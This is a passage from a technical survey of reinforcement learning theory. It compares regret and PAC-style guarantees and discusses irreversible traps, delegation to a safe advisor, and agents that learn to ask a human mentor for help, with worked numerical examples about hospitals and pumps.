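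1/Δ_p + p·K·Δ_p,

where Δ_p is the smallest gap that remains, and the designer can use whichever p gives the lowest value. Suppose one case in a thousand has a gap of 0.0001 and all others have a gap of at least 0.1. Over 100,000 episodes, the expression is 10,000 if we include every case but only 20 if we leave out the rare ones. In the worst case, Chen and Zhang's bound keeps the √(SAH³K) rate, with an extra factor of √(log L) if an adversary picks from L possible sets of available actions.

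### Beyond small tables

All these bounds for MDPs grow with the number of states S, so they are of little use for an agent that sees camera images or a patient's full history. For such problems, theorists describe each state and action by d numerical features and assume that the rewards and transition probabilities depend on them in a simple way. The regret bound can then contain d instead of S.

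The simplest assumption is that the dependence on features is linear. *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (2026) describes this as fundamentally restrictive for transition probabilities. The paper instead uses a model that gives each possible next state a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Earlier bounds for this model contained a constant that grows with the number of reachable states, which could cancel the advantage of using features.

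*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) also changes the reference, comparing its agent with the policy that does best when the environment differs from the training environment in the most harmful way allowed. With linear features and one way of measuring the difference, the regret bound is of the order of H²d(1 + √σ)√K, where σ is the size of the difference allowed. Raising σ from 0 to 1 doubles the bound.

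Some problems need no deliberate exploration. An agent managing a warehouse's stock learns about customer demand whatever it orders, as long as it can observe unmet demand. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies tasks in which all the uncertainty comes from outside factors like demand. It proves a regret bound proportional to √K for an agent that always takes the action that looks best, although the bound also grows with the number of values the outside factor can take.

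Any of these bounds can fail if its assumption about the features is wrong. Steier warns against applying linear bounds to arbitrary features from a deep neural network. To test the features, Steier suggests collecting data with a random policy, fitting linear value functions to part of it and measuring their errors on the rest. If the errors grow with the horizon, the linear model is wrong for the task and the guarantee doesn't apply.

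## Does a good bound on one measure give a good bound on the other?

Theorists usually prove a bound on regret or on the number of bad episodes, but not both, as Dann and colleagues observed in 2017. A hospital with a regret bound for its blood pressure program may still want to know how many patients could receive a poor policy, and a hospital with a bound on bad episodes may want to know the total loss. For a run of known length, arithmetic converts either bound into the other, but the result can be much weaker than a bound proved directly.

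### From regret to bad episodes

Every bad episode adds more than ε to the regret, and no episode reduces the regret if the reference policy is optimal. The bad episodes alone therefore contribute at least ε·N_ε, which gives

N_ε ≤ R(K)/ε.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, an algorithm's regret after K episodes is at most 5√K, and an episode counts as bad if its shortfall exceeds 0.1. After 10,000 episodes the regret is at most 500, so at most 5,000 episodes were bad. After a million episodes the regret is at most 5,000, so at most 50,000 were bad. The bound on the number of bad episodes has grown tenfold, even though it has fallen from 50% to 5% of all episodes, and it will keep growing for as long as the agent runs.

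A better conversion would not fix this. Dann and colleagues prove that for any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, some algorithm satisfies the bound on some MDP and still makes infinitely many mistakes there. For example, an agent might use an optimal policy except in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it fails completely. Its regret after a million episodes is 20, far below the 5,000 that the bound allows, but it never stops failing. Dann and colleagues point out that a hospital could give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment and still have an optimal regret bound.

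### From bad episodes to regret

Now suppose we have a limit on the count, N_ε ≤ C/ε², and no shortfall exceeds 1. The bad episodes cost at most 1 each and all the others at most ε each, so

R(K) ≤ εK + C/ε².

A smaller ε means less loss in the good episodes but allows more bad ones. The regret bound is smallest at ε = (2C/K)^(1/3), where it is about 1.9·C^(1/3)·K^(2/3). With C = 100 and K = 1,000,000, ε is about 0.058 and the regret is at most about 87,700. Jaksch and colleagues gave the same exponent, 2/3, for R-MAX.

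An algorithm can come close to this worst case by failing completely in all of the roughly 29,200 bad episodes that the limit allows and then keeping a policy that is 0.058 short of optimal. Its regret would be about 86,000. Dann and colleagues use an algorithm of this kind to prove that a limit of order 1/ε² on the number of bad episodes, at a single tolerance ε, can't guarantee that regret grows more slowly than K^(2/3).

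Even this rate requires the designer to know K in advance and choose the tolerance ε to suit it. With a fixed ε, regret can grow linearly, because the agent can keep incurring losses smaller than ε indefinitely.

The result is much better if the limit on the count holds for every tolerance at once. Regret is the area under the graph of the counts, so

R(K) ≤ ∫₀¹ min{K, C/ε²} dε = 2√(CK) − C.

With the same C and K, this is 19,900. Tolerances below 0.01 contribute 10,000, because C/ε² exceeds a million there and the limit is the number of episodes. Larger tolerances contribute the other 9,900.

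The improvement comes from limiting how bad the bad episodes can be. The limit at 0.058 alone allows all 29,200 of them to be complete failures, but the limits at other tolerances allow at most 10,000 episodes with a shortfall above 0.1 and 400 with one above 0.5.

| Number of episodes | Regret bound from the count at one tolerance, chosen to suit K | Regret bound from the counts at every tolerance |
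|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,070 | 1,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 87,700 | 19,900 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,890,000 | 199,900 |

### Why expected regret and a finite count conflict

Dann and colleagues prove that, once the tolerance is small enough, no algorithm can guarantee on every two-armed bandit both sublinear expected regret and a limited number of mistakes over an endless run.

To see why, suppose drug A cures 60% of patients, and drug B cures either 50% or 70%. The agent doesn't know which.

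Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an agent has at most N bad episodes at some tolerance below 0.1, however long it runs. If B cures 50% of patients, each use of B is a bad episode, because the shortfall of 0.1 exceeds the tolerance. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent gives B to at most N patients.

Now suppose B cures 70%. By bad luck, the agent may see the same results as before. Each cure with B is 1.4 times as likely as when B cured 50% (0.7/0.5), and each failure is 0.6 times as likely (0.3/0.5). Results with A are as likely as before. Any history in which at most N patients get B is therefore at least 0.6^N times as likely as before. So there is a chance of at least (1 − δ)·0.6^N that the agent again gives B to at most N patients, although B is now the better drug. It then loses an average of 0.1 cures for every patient who gets A, for ever.

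The expected regret therefore grows by at least 0.1·(1 − δ)·0.6^N per patient in the long run. With N = 10 and δ = 0.05, that is about 570 lost cures per million patients. This rate shrinks exponentially as N grows, so for a cautious agent it could be too small to matter in a real hospital. But because it is never zero, the expected regret still grows linearly with the number of patients.

An agent can avoid this only by testing B forever. If B is worse, each test is a bad episode, so the number of bad episodes grows without limit. The logarithm in the Lai–Robbins lower bound describes how much of this testing an agent needs.

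### Guarantees for every tolerance at once

Dann and colleagues propose the *uniform-PAC* guarantee to connect the two measures. An algorithm has this guarantee if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its number of bad episodes stays below a polynomial in 1/ε for every tolerance ε at once. The polynomial may also depend on the problem's size and on log(1/δ).

An ordinary PAC guarantee follows immediately for each tolerance. With the same probability, the shortfall also tends to zero, because for any ε there is a last episode in which the shortfall exceeds it. The agent that fails in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has very low regret but no such last episode. Finally, if the limit on the count is of the order of C₁/ε + C₂/ε², the area argument gives a regret of at most

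Õ(√(C₂K) + max{C₁, C₂})

for every K at once, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

This does not contradict the impossibility result, because that result concerns expected regret. A uniform-PAC algorithm may fail in a fraction δ of runs, and in those runs it may abandon the better drug and lose reward forever. Expected regret includes that loss, but a high-probability bound on regret does not. Dann and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that picks a policy at random at the start and never changes it. The policy is inferior with probability δ and optimal otherwise, so the algorithm's regret is zero with probability 1 − δ. But if δ = 0.05 and the inferior policy has a shortfall of 0.1 per episode, the expected regret is 5,000 per million episodes.

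The conflict matters much less when a run has a known length. The designer can then set δ = 1/K, as in the regret bounds that Zamir and colleagues convert. With this choice, failed runs add very little to the expected regret, and the limit on bad episodes rises only slightly. Only an agent that may run indefinitely has to give up one of the two guarantees.

### How UBEV stops returning to bad actions

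Dann and colleagues designed UBEV ("upper bounding the expected next state value"), the first algorithm with a useful uniform-PAC guarantee. Like UCB-VI, it is optimistic and plans backwards from the last step of the episode, but its confidence intervals shrink differently.

In UCRL2 and UCB-VI, the width of an interval is roughly √(log k / n), where k is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. Suppose a bandit algorithm uses this width and has tried an inferior arm 1,000 times. The arm's observed average is 0.12 below the true average of the best arm, so the algorithm has a reason to try it again only if the width exceeds 0.12. After 10,000 episodes, the width is about 0.096 and the algorithm does not try the arm. But log k keeps growing while n stays at 1,000. After about 1.8 million episodes, the width passes 0.12 and the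 algorithm tries the arm again. A few more tries narrow the interval, but the growth of log k eventually widens it again, so the algorithm never permanently stops trying the inferior arm.

UBEV's width is

√((2·log log n + log(18SAH/δ)) / n).

The width of an arm's confidence interval depends on how often the agent has tried that arm, not on how many episodes have passed. With two arms and δ = 0.05, the width falls below 0.12 after about 720 tries. After that, the agent has no reason to try the arm again, and neither the arm's average nor its width changes unless it does.

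The intervals have to be wide enough to remain correct over an endless number of tries. An average of n observations deviates from its true value by an amount on the order of √(log log n / n) infinitely often as n grows, a result known as the *law of the iterated logarithm*. An interval that shrank any faster would eventually be wrong. Dann and colleagues note that a simpler method would also give a uniform-PAC guarantee, which is to allow the interval after n tries a failure probability proportional to δ/n². This leads to widths of about √(log n / n), which are wider than necessary. Between 1,000 and a million tries, log n rises from 6.9 to 13.8 but log log n only from 1.9 to 2.6.

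Older PAC algorithms such as MoRmax and Delayed Q-learning do not have a uniform-PAC guarantee because they require ε as an input and eventually stop improving. Removing the stopping rule would not give them one, since their confidence intervals are valid for only a finite number of episodes.

Up to logarithmic factors, UBEV's bad-episode count at every tolerance ε is at most of the order of

(SAH⁴/ε²) · min{1 + εS²A, S},

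and its regret is at most of the order of H²(√(SAK) + S³A²). For long runs, this regret bound exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of √H. The bound on the count comes within a factor of H of the lower bound, SAH³/ε², when ε is below 1/(S²A).

For the blood pressure program, that means a tolerance below 1/300 of a good week. Ignoring constants and logarithms, UBEV's bound at a tolerance of one week is about 6.2 million patients, while the lower bound is 51,840. So UBEV shows that one algorithm can have near-optimal growth rates on both measures, but its bound doesn't give the hospital a usable limit.

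The definition covers only tasks divided into episodes, and Dann and colleagues left continuing runs to later work. Steier reports that He, Zhou and Gu have since extended uniform-PAC guarantees to problems with linear features. Steier also lists an open problem, which is to find such guarantees for kernel methods and very large neural networks under assumptions that can be checked from data.

### Turning a low-regret learner into one policy

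The hospital may also want to stop learning and use a single policy from then on. The policy from the last episode is a risky choice, because low regret doesn't guarantee that any particular episode was good. If the agent that fails in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on stopped after episode 524,288, which is a power of two, its last policy would be useless.

Chi Jin and others suggested a simple alternative in 2018. Run the algorithm for K episodes, pick one of the episodes at random, and output the policy that the algorithm used in it. Chen and colleagues give a short proof that this works. The expected shortfall of the chosen policy is the average over all the episodes, E[R(K)]/K. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that can't be negative exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's shortfall is at most

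E[R(K)] / (δK).

If the expected regret is at most 5√K, the shortfall is within ε once K reaches 25/(ε²δ²). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that takes a million episodes. This agrees with the earlier calculation that at most 50,000 of a million episodes are bad, so a random draw picks a bad one at most 5% of the time. The method depends on the share of bad episodes, so it works even though their number has no limit.

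Converting a regret bound into a sample complexity guarantee takes many episodes if the hospital wants to be very sure of the result. The required number grows with 1/δ², which is 400 at δ = 0.05. For the best identification algorithms, it grows only with log(1/δ), which is about 3. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann, 2022) cites a refinement that reduces 1/δ² to log(1/δ)².

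Chen and colleagues use the random draw to turn the best regret rate, √(SAH³K), into an identification rate of SAH³/ε² episodes, which is optimal apart from logarithmic factors. They set δ = 1/log(SAH) so that 1/δ² counts as a logarithmic factor. For the blood pressure program, this δ is about 0.17, so the hospital would have a one in six chance of getting a policy that misses the tolerance.

One could also keep all K policies and draw a new one for each future patient. As Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) explain in *Beyond No Regret*, the average shortfall of this mixture is at most ε after a number of episodes that grows only with log(1/δ). But some patients would get policies from the program's first days, when it had almost no data. The standard definition of identification excludes this method because it requires a single policy.

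A learner can also decide when to stop. BPI-UCRL, which Tirinzoni and colleagues analyse, chooses its actions essentially as UCB-VI does. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the best achievable return and stops when they differ by at most ε. It then outputs the policy that looks best under its pessimistic estimates. In the worst case it needs on the order of SAH⁴·log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, up to further logarithmic factors. This is H times the best possible rate, but it avoids the factor of 1/δ².

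### When low regret slows learning down

These are worst-case results. On a particular problem, an algorithm that keeps its regret low can take far longer than necessary to find the best policy. Bubeck and colleagues showed this kind of conflict in bandits, and Wagenmaker and colleagues later gave an example that depends on how actions move the agent between states.

A medical version of the example could start by giving each patient drug A or drug B. Drug A is better, but it causes a complication in a fraction p of patients, while drug B causes it in everyone. Every patient then needs a second treatment, and the program has to learn which one is best for patients with the complication and which is best for those without it.

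A low-regret algorithm gives almost everyone drug A, so it sees only about pK complications in K episodes. Let Δ₁ be the gap between the best second treatment and the alternative for patients without the complication, and Δ₂ the gap for patients with it. The algorithm needs about 1/Δ₂² patients with the complication to find the better treatment for them. Leaving out constants and a factor of log(1/δ), the number of episodes needed to identify the best policy is

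- at least 1/Δ₁² + 1/(pΔ₂²) for any low-regret algorithm,
- at most 1/Δ₁² + 1/Δ₂² for MOCA, the algorithm that Wagenmaker and colleagues propose.

If p = 0.01 and both gaps are 0.1, these come to 10,100 and 200 respectively. MOCA is faster because it deliberately gives patients drug B to study the complication. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a hospital it causes the kind of loss that a regret bound limits.

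MOCA works backwards from the last step and treats each state as a separate bandit. To reach the states it needs to sample, it runs a low-regret algorithm with an artificial reward in place of the real one. This reward is 1 if the agent reaches one of those states and tries the action being tested there, and 0 otherwise. So low regret is useful for exploration too, as long as the reward matches what the agent needs to learn.

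The example requires the program to find the exact optimum. If the program chooses the wrong treatment for the complication, it loses 0.1 for one patient in a hundred, or 0.001 per patient on average. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, it wouldn't need to learn about the complication and the advantage of MOCA would disappear, but the few patients with the complication would still get the wrong treatment.

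Wagenmaker and colleagues also construct problems in which the difference remains for approximate solutions. Each problem has S states and two decisions per episode, and the best first action reveals little about what to do next. For small ε, a low-regret algorithm needs at least on the order of S·log(1/δ)/ε episodes, however the designer analyses its data. MOCA needs a number of episodes that is at most polynomial in S, up to logarithmic factors, and does not keep growing as ε shrinks. With S = 20 and ε = one in a million, the low-regret algorithm needs at least on the order of 20 million·log(1/δ) episodes.

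A further obstacle, found by Tirinzoni and colleagues, is that an agent can perform well long before anyone can be sure that it does. To use the random draw, the designer has to know in advance how many episodes are enough. A worst-case regret bound provides this number, but a bound that depends on the gaps between actions doesn't, because the designer doesn't know the gaps.

*Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a case in which every action gives the same reward but the agent doesn't know this. Every policy is optimal, so the regret is zero from the first episode. But no reasonable algorithm can declare a policy near-optimal until it has estimated the value of all the others.

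Tirinzoni and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They construct an MDP with many optimal actions, in which the average regret of some algorithm falls below εδ after a number of episodes that grows only with the logarithm of SA. Any algorithm that identifies a near-optimal policy there needs on average at least

SA·log(1/(4δ)) / (16ε²)

episodes. The difference becomes very large as the problem grows, although the constants delay it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two formulas cross at roughly 300,000 state-action pairs.

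Optimistic algorithms do much better when transitions are deterministic, meaning that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. A version of BPI-UCRL adapted to this case comes within a factor of H³ of the lower bound for the particular problem. When transitions are random, Tirinzoni and colleagues' bound for BPI-UCRL grows in inverse proportion to the smallest probability with which a policy might reach a state, as in the example of the rare complication.

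*Towards Instance-Optimality* also proves the first general lower bound on how many episodes identification takes in each particular MDP when δ is very small. The PEDEL algorithm nearly matches this bound but has to list every policy. The blood pressure program has 3¹²⁰ policies, or about 10⁵⁷, so PEDEL could never run on it. The paper leaves open whether a practical algorithm can do as well.

### Two views of one problem, or two different aims?

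Steier writes that results for PAC and regret can carry over in both directions. Ma and Lee write that low regret does not imply low sample complexity, and vice versa. Both are right because they mean different guarantees. For Steier, a PAC guarantee concerns the policy that an algorithm outputs, and an algorithm with low regret can output a good policy by drawing at random from the policies it used. A uniform-PAC guarantee also leads to a regret bound. Ma and Lee instead count the time steps at which a running agent has a poor policy.

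The bounds for their algorithm EUBRL show how much a conversion can lose in their setting. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret over T steps is at most

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A/(1 − γ)².

For the heating program with ten temperature bands, three settings and γ = 0.9, this regret bound is about 203,000 over a million minutes. Dividing it by a tolerance of 1 gives a bound of 203,000 poor minutes, whereas the direct bound on the count is 60,000. Over 100 million minutes, the converted bound rises to about 1.8 million, while the direct bound stays at 60,000. Converting the count bound into a regret bound also gives a looser result. If 60,000 of a million minutes have the maximum shortfall of 10 and the rest have a shortfall of 1, the regret is about 1.5 million, more than seven times the direct regret bound.

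The bandit argument rules out a finite count of mistakes over an endless run for any algorithm whose expected regret is sublinear on every problem. Steier writes that regret analyses can be converted back into PAC guarantees if they are tight enough, but this fails for expected regret if we apply it to such counts, however tight the analysis is.

EUBRL has near-optimal bounds on both regret and sample complexity, but Ma and Lee's theorem for general priors bounds only one of them at a time. Which one depends on how strongly the designer sets the algorithm to respond to uncertainty. UBEV has bounds on both with a single setting, but only in tasks with episodes, and its regret bound may fail in a fraction δ of runs.

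## What do the measures say when a mistake cannot be undone?

Ma and Lee define regret by comparing the agent with an optimal policy that takes over from the agent's current state. Jaksch and colleagues compare the agent with an optimal policy that has been running since the first step. The choice matters most when the environment contains a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover the lost reward.

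### Two comparisons with the same name

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a trap with only two states. We can picture a program that runs a pump and chooses setting a or setting b every minute. Setting a pumps water and earns a reward of 1. Setting b burns out the motor, and the program earns nothing from then on, whichever setting it chooses.

Suppose the program uses setting a for ten minutes and then tries b. Over 1,000 minutes it earns 10, while a policy that always chose a would have earned 1,000. Its *path-based regret* is therefore 990. In this comparison, the agent and the reference policy start in the same state and each follows its own path:

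path-based regret = (expected total reward of the reference policy from the start) − (expected total reward of the agent).

*State-based regret* adds up the shortfalls from the states that the agent visits:

state-based regret = the sum over all steps t of V*(s_t) − V^(A_t)(s_t),

where A_t is the agent's policy at step t, as in Kakade's count. Once the motor has burnt out, both values are zero, because an optimal policy couldn't pump water either. Only the first eleven minutes contribute, when the program is heading for the mistake or making it. With a discount factor of 0.9, they add up to about 69. If the run lasts a million minutes, the state-based regret is still 69, but the path-based regret is 999,990.

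The sample complexity of exploration is also state-based. At a tolerance of 1, it counts eleven mistakes in this run, none of them in the 989 minutes when the motor is dead. An algorithm can therefore satisfy the PAC-MDP definition even if it destroys the pump almost immediately.

The two comparisons can differ even when there is no trap. Jaksch and colleagues point out that if the discount factor is zero, any policy that maximises the immediate reward has a state-based regret of zero, though it may never move to the states with the best rewards. Suppose a robot earns 0.1 per minute in the hall, nothing during the minute it takes to walk to the kitchen, and 1 per minute in the kitchen. A robot that stays in the hall has no state-based regret, because only its next reward counts and walking would lower it. After 1,000 minutes, it has earned about 900 less than it could have. Jaksch and colleagues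 also find it odd to sum discounted shortfalls over a run, because discounting is meant to give later steps less weight, yet the sum gives every step the same weight.

A low state-based regret means that the agent mostly does as well as it can in the situation it is in. The pump's owner needs the path-based regret to know how much was lost while the agent learned.

### Why no agent can guarantee sublinear regret

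Now suppose there is a second kind of pump, on which setting a burns out the motor and setting b works. The program must choose a setting in the first minute, and it learns which kind of pump it has only from the result. If it chooses a with probability p, it immediately destroys the first kind of pump with probability 1 − p and the second kind with probability p. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so the program's expected path-based regret over T minutes is at least T/2 on the corresponding kind of pump.

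A safe option doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the pump has a low setting that always earns 0.5 and an untested high setting that earns 1 on some pumps and burns out the motor on others. The program uses the low setting for τ minutes and then tries the high one. If the high setting works, the program has lost 0.5 in each of the τ minutes it waited. If the motor burns out, the program loses 0.5 in each of the remaining T − τ minutes. The two losses add up to

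0.5τ + 0.5(T − τ) = 0.5T.

Both kinds of pump behave identically until the program tries the high setting, so τ is the same for both. Over 1,000 minutes, the losses on the two pumps total 500, so at least one of them is 250 or more. A program that never tries the high setting has τ = T and loses all 500 on the good pump.

*Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) calls this kind of dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untested action might lead to very high reward forever or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

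The dilemma does not arise under state-based regret. If the program tries the high setting in the first minute, its regret is zero on the good pump. On the bad pump, with a discount factor of 0.9, its regret is 5 and never increases after that.

### Resets and other ways around traps

Most regret theorems avoid the impossibility result by assuming that no mistake is permanent. In tasks with episodes, a reset makes this assumption hold. If the program gets a new pump every twelve hours, burning out a motor loses at most 720 minutes of pumping, and the bounds for tasks with episodes apply. But someone has to supply the pumps, and a reset does not undo harm that the blood pressure program has already done to a patient.

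As Kosoy argues, most learning methods with guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. The second assumption is reasonable in a simulator, but it is unacceptable for spacecraft or surgery if the simulator leaves out details that matter.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) studies agents that can call a human after a mistake, such as a robot arm pushing an object out of its reach. The human then returns the robot to a starting state. This makes resets less frequent, but it works only for mistakes that a human can reverse.

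For a single run without episodes, Jaksch and colleagues rule out traps by assuming a finite diameter. They write that some such condition "seems necessary" for interesting bounds against an optimal policy. A slightly looser assumption is that the MDP is *weakly communicating*. It can then contain states to which the agent can't return, provided that every policy eventually leads to the same group of states and that the agent can move freely within this group. According to *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), this is still one of the most general settings with positive results. The pump doesn't qualify, because one policy keeps it running forever and another destroys it.

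Even a finite diameter can be too large for the regret bound to be useful. If a mechanic repairs the burnt-out pump after a year on average, the diameter is about 526,000 minutes. With two states, two settings and δ = 0.05, the UCRL2 bound then stays above the largest possible regret for about 200 billion years.

State-based regret takes every past mistake as given, so it needs no assumption that the agent can recover. But a learner that does well by this standard in a wide range of environments may have to be reckless. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that *asymptotically optimal* agents, whose shortfall, measured from their current situation, tends to zero, have to "try everything" infinitely often. Under a further assumption, which roughly excludes environments that guarantee near-maximal reward forever, every conceivable event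 eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. Since the agent's own destruction is one such event, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", the paper's term for being so limited that it can't destroy itself.

### An advisor who never enters a trap

The impossibility result doesn't apply if someone already knows which actions are safe. In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor. The advisor's action affects the environment just as the agent's own would, and the agent sees both the action and the next state.

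Kosoy requires two things of the advisor in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
- The advisor takes a long-run optimal action with a probability greater than some fixed number q.

Such an advisor can still perform badly. In a bandit, every action is safe in this sense, so an advisor who picks arms at random can meet the requirement. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would have linear regret. To do better, an agent has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe and then work out for itself which of them are best.

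The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies how the environment behaves and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It gives every hypothesis the same probability.
2. At the start of each interval of a fixed length, it draws one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities. For the rest of the interval, it plans to follow a policy that is optimal under that hypothesis.
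3. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take this action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it delegates.
4. After each step, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

If the algorithm discards the hypothesis it is following, it spends the rest of the interval taking actions that pass the safety check, and delegates when none do.

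The check in step 3 works because the advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take under the true hypothesis is safe. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it takes an action on its own only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis.

With the two kinds of pump, the agent might draw the hypothesis that setting *a* is safe. Under the other hypothesis, the advisor would never choose *a*, so the agent delegates. The advisor chooses the setting that works, which lets the agent rule out the wrong hypothesis, so a single delegation solves the problem without any loss.

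In general, one delegation may not be enough, but each gives the agent some information. Under the hypothesis the agent is following, the advisor takes the planned action with probability greater than q, while under at least one other hypothesis the advisor never takes it, so the advisor's choices help the agent tell the two apart. Because the list of hypotheses is finite, the agent has a limited amount to learn, which limits the number of delegations.

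Without the threshold in step 4, a very unlikely hypothesis could keep the agent delegating for a long time. The threshold lets the agent take small risks, but it may also cause the agent to discard the true hypothesis by mistake, after which the safety check no longer protects it.

Let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so that the total discounted reward is at most h. Kosoy proves that

- the path-based regret is at most of the order of h^(3/4),
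- the number of delegations is of the order of h^(1/4), except with a probability that tends to zero as h grows.

Ignoring constants, an effective horizon of 100 million steps gives 100 delegations and a regret of one million, which is 1% of the maximum reward.

The constants make these figures optimistic. With ten hypotheses, three actions and q = 0.1, the regret bound is below the maximum possible regret only if h exceeds about 300 million. This calculation sets Kosoy's unspecified constant to 1 and the measure of how bad a non-fatal mistake can be to 9. The theorem also covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer must tune the algorithm to a particular discount factor in advance.

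The condition on the advisor is the most demanding. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), an earlier version of the work, calls this condition unrealistic for humans in the real world. It also makes the model unsuitable for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes, because the advisor would already have to be able to avoid them all.

Michael Cohen raised a different objection in a comment on the 2017 version. One of its proofs assumes that the agent can reach every state from the starting state, and discards any state it can't reach. Cohen wrote that this might leave only one state, and that the result seemed to apply only to *ergodic* environments, which have no traps. But the assumption requires only that the agent can get into each state, not that it can get back out. The agent can reach the pump's burnt-out state from the start, so the proof keeps that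 state even though there is no way back. The discarded states can't affect the agent because it can never reach them.

According to the 2019 paper, most known regret bounds either require episodes or assume that there are no traps. This is more accurate than a second statement that Cohen rightly questioned, that standard regret bounds apply only to tasks with episodes, because the UCRL2 bound needs no episodes.

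### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a human mentor what to do at any step of a single run. They published the latest version of their work as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The mentor is the reference policy, and the regret is path-based:

R(T) = E[the mentor's total reward over T steps] − E[the agent's total reward over T steps],

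where both start in the same state and then act separately. If the mentor's first action leads to a state with a reward of 1 forever and the agent's first action leads to one with no reward, the agent's regret is T − 1.

Plaut and colleagues want this regret to be sublinear, and the number of questions too, so that the agent needs the mentor less and less often. An agent that asked at every step would have no regret but would never become self-sufficient. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, which makes the theorem more general but also means that the agent can enter traps without any regret if the mentor sometimes does.

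The agent can limit its questions only if the answers tell it something about other states. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption *local generalization*. Let s and s′ be two states, and suppose that in s the agent takes the action that the mentor would take in s′. Compared with the mentor's actual choice in s, this may change the probability of any outcome by at most

L × (the distance between s and s′),

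where L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. They give the example of X-rays, where a spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at exactly 3 mm, a suitable description of the state would have to place the two spots far apart.

The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version of the theorem requires the class to have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the smallest mistake bound that a learner can guarantee for it, like the limit of nine mistakes for the spam filter. The other version allows some more complex classes but requires the next state to be sufficiently random. An assumption of this kind is necessary because in general an algorithm either asks the mentor in a constant share of steps or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online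 Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut and others, 2025) proves.

At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It guesses the mentor's action with a prediction algorithm that it has trained on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. Among the unfamiliar states in which it has asked for help, it finds the nearest one where the mentor took the guessed action.
3. If this state is farther away than a set threshold, or if there is none, it asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. Otherwise it follows its guess.

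The agent also asks at random in a small share of steps, so that the prediction algorithm keeps learning in familiar states.

A run of a million steps, with a single number describing the state, illustrates the proof. We set L and the Littlestone dimension to 1 and ignore constants and logarithms. The agent asks about 31,600 random questions, enough to limit wrong guesses to about 32. When the agent acts on a wrong guess, the mentor has taken the same action in a state within the threshold distance of 0.001, so the error changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.001. All the wrong guesses together change it by at most 0.032.

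This total limits how far the agent can drift from the mentor's path. At any time, the agent's chance of being in a trap is at most 3.2 percentage points higher than the mentor's. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this drift lowers the agent's reward by at most 0.032 per step on average, or about 32,000 over the whole run.

Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts to prove this:

- the mentor's reward on its own path, minus the reward for taking the mentor's actions in the agent's states,
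- the reward for taking the mentor's actions in the agent's states, minus the agent's actual reward.

The first part is the reward lost by reaching worse states, and the second is the reward lost by choosing worse actions there. They call the first part "state-based regret", but it is different from the state-based regret defined above. Almost all of the 32,000 comes from the first part, because even a small chance of a permanent loss adds a lot of expected regret over a long run.

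This also explains why the threshold must shrink as the run gets longer. If the total chance of entering a trap stayed at 3%, the expected regret would grow linearly. Expected regret is sublinear only if that chance tends to zero as T increases.

For a state described by n numbers, the bounds on the regret and on the number of questions both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. Over a million steps, this is about 31,600 for n = 1, but 534,000 for n = 10 and 934,000 for n = 100. An agent with a hundred measurements could thus ask for help in 93% of its first million steps and still be within the bound. The growth is so fast because the agent may need an answer near every point of an n-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start could reduce it considerably.

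They acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is a major open problem. The agent must also observe the full state, and each step takes a great deal of computation.

### How new is the guarantee?

Plaut and colleagues describe their result as the first guarantee of sublinear regret for general MDPs, including those with traps. Two papers from 2019 had already proved regret bounds in environments with traps for agents that receive outside help.

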